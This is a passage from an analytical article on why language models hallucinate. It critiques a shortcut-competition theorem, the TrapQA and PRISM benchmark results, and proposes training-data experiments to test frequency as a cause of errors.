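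Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning 36.4%. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models was wrong. The questions require no obscure knowledge, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the errors. But many of the errors are poor advice rather than false statements, so they fit the usual meaning of hallucination only loosely.

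In the best-known example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the user would then arrive without the car.

The Wisconsin group explains such errors as a competition between two paths. Each path combines a cue in the prompt with a task that the cue suggests. In this case, "50 metres" suggests choosing transport by distance, and "car wash" suggests getting the car to where it is needed. Their theorem compares the probabilities of the two answers:

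P(walk) / P(drive) ≳ [π(distance) / π(car)] × [P(walk | distance) / P(drive | car)] ≳ 1

The symbol ≳ means "greater than or approximately equal to", π is how often the cue and its task occur together in the training text, and P(walk | distance) is the probability of "walk" if the model follows the distance path. As an example with invented figures, suppose the distance path is eight times as common as the car path and each path gives its answer with a probability of 90%. The ratio is then 8, and the model recommends walking about eight times in nine.

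### A theorem that assumes much of its result

The model of two paths rests on Bayes' rule, which would normally add another factor for how much better the prompt fits one path than the other. A question about a car wash fits the car path much better. If it fitted 20 times better, the ratio would fall from 8 to 0.4, and the language model would recommend driving about 71% of the time.

The theorem's Assumption 3.1 sets this factor to 1 for the cues, and Assumption 3.2 does the same for the tasks. The prompt then activates the two candidates but doesn't shift the balance between them, so the model takes the more common path, which the theorem defines as the shortcut. These assumptions come close to stating that the model neglects the deciding information in the prompt, which is the behavior that needed explaining.

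The proof also has a gap. It drops a factor on the grounds that it is bounded and doesn't depend on the prompt, but such a factor need not be close to 1. Suppose both cues are equally common in the training text. "50 metres" goes with the distance task half the time and with the car task the other half, while "car wash" goes with the car task 10% of the time and never with the distance task. The distance path is then five times as common as the car path. But Assumption 3.2 allows only these two tasks, so "car wash" now always leads to the car task, while "50 metres" leads to the distance task only half the time. If the paths are equally confident in their answers, "drive" is at least twice as likely as "walk", although by the theorem "walk" should be more likely.

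The researchers defend Assumption 3.1 by arguing that it describes cues that rarely occur together in the training text. A model that had often seen them together could have learned which one matters, and might avoid the error. They also acknowledge that assuming only two paths and no influence from the prompt is a simplification, and they extend the result. If the paths lead to separate answers and the prompt can strengthen or weaken each path by a factor of at most B, the shortcut still wins when its total advantage in the training text exceeds B². With B = 3, that means being more than nine times as common.

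This version is more reasonable, because a very strong habit could outweigh moderate evidence. But whether a model follows a shortcut now depends on B and on the frequencies in the training text, and the researchers measured neither. If the defence is right, errors should be more common when the two cues seldom appear together, which others could test on a model with public training text. TrapQA's scientists may be a poor test, since people with such similar careers probably often appear in the same lists of prize-winners.

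Errors on TrapQA depended heavily on the prompt and on how much the model reasoned. Adding the profiles to the prompt cut DeepSeek's error rate without reasoning from 37% to 3%, and more thinking cut Claude's from 24% to 6%. The training text was the same in each comparison, at least for Claude, so frequencies in that text can't explain the change by themselves.

In the most direct test of frequency, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if common names acted as shortcuts. The researchers scored each scientist's fame by the length of their Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. The result held in all eight configurations. Claude's error rate with low thinking, for example, was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% in the rest. One possible reason is that models know more about famous people,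 including the fact that rules them out.

The researchers conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular prize, institution or field, rather than fame in general. That could be right, but they didn't count such links in any training text. They acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and doesn't show that frequency is the only cause of any error.

### Sorting errors by the type of question

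Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to locate causes on a larger scale by writing separate questions for each kind of failure. They tested 24 models on their benchmark of 9,448 questions in four categories.

| Category | Questions | Typical content | Error rates of the 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 2,078 | Invented things, private information, recent news | 5.6% to 18.4% |
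| Wrong knowledge | 1,933 | Misconceptions, easily confused people and things | 13.8% to 26.2% |
| Reasoning | 2,995 | Mathematics, code, logic, summaries | 17.2% to 54.5% |
| Instruction following | 2,442 | Length limits, required languages and formats | 10.9% to 32.5% |

Averaged over the four categories, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 13.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 14.3%. The small Llama 3 8B had the highest, 32.0%. Open models came close to commercial ones on missing knowledge but lagged in reasoning and instruction following. Wu and colleagues call all of these hallucination rates, but they calculate them as 100 minus the model's score, so a reply that is merely too long also raises the rate.

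A model can get a question wrong for a reason other than the one its category names. Of the questions on missing knowledge, 857 are on specialist subjects such as science and medicine, mostly taken from existing question sets, and a model may well have learned the answers. The other 1,221 are about invented, private or recent things, and errors on those also depend on how readily a model guesses. The low error rates in this category therefore don't show that missing knowledge causes few errors elsewhere.

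Wu and colleagues partly concede this point, writing that misleading context can take over when a model lacks the knowledge or has it but doesn't retrieve it. The label "missing knowledge" therefore also covers unused knowledge. TrapQA's question about Einstein and Witten would fit best under "wrong knowledge" because it involves two easily confused people, but a model can fail it while giving the right facts about both.

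In the same work, Wu and colleagues compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on worked mathematics problems. The error rate fell from 95% to 89% in mathematics, but rose from 43% to 67% on the wrong-knowledge questions and from 35% to 62% in instruction following. The questions were the same before and after, so their category can't explain the additional errors. The model may have lost facts, lost access to them, or learned a style of answering that suits mathematics but few other tasks.

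They also compared where the models' attention went. In cases of wrong knowledge, attention was spread out rather than focused on the evidence in the prompt. In cases of missing knowledge, it was concentrated on misleading words. Since they didn't change the attention and rerun the model, these patterns may accompany the errors without causing them.

### Three methods and one wrong birthday

The three approaches change different things and make different predictions:

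| Work | What the researchers change | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The rest of the prompt, while the suspected trigger stays | The false answer returns with the trigger, more often if the two are common together in the training text |
| TrapQA | Whether the model gets names, profiles or a question about one fact | Models fail on facts they know when a more common association points to the other answer |
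| Wu and colleagues | The type of question and, for one model, its training | A remedy for one kind of failure can make another worse |

Suppose a model gives the hypothetical chemist Ilse Varga the violinist's birthday, 17 September. Sun and colleagues' algorithm might find that the words "Varga" and "born" still produce this date when the rest of the text is nonsense. Probes like TrapQA's might show that the model reliably gives 4 March as the chemist's birthday when asked in several wordings. PRISM's categories would add little, because they depend on where its designers placed the question.

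The trigger and the probes would be good evidence that the model had the right date and that another association overrode it. They wouldn't show that the model gave the violinist's date because it was more common in the training text. With a model like OLMo, researchers could count how often each date appears with the surname, then train a copy on fewer pages about the violinist. If the copy answered 4 March, and removing the same number of unrelated pages made no difference, that would show that the violinist's greater presence in the training text caused the error.
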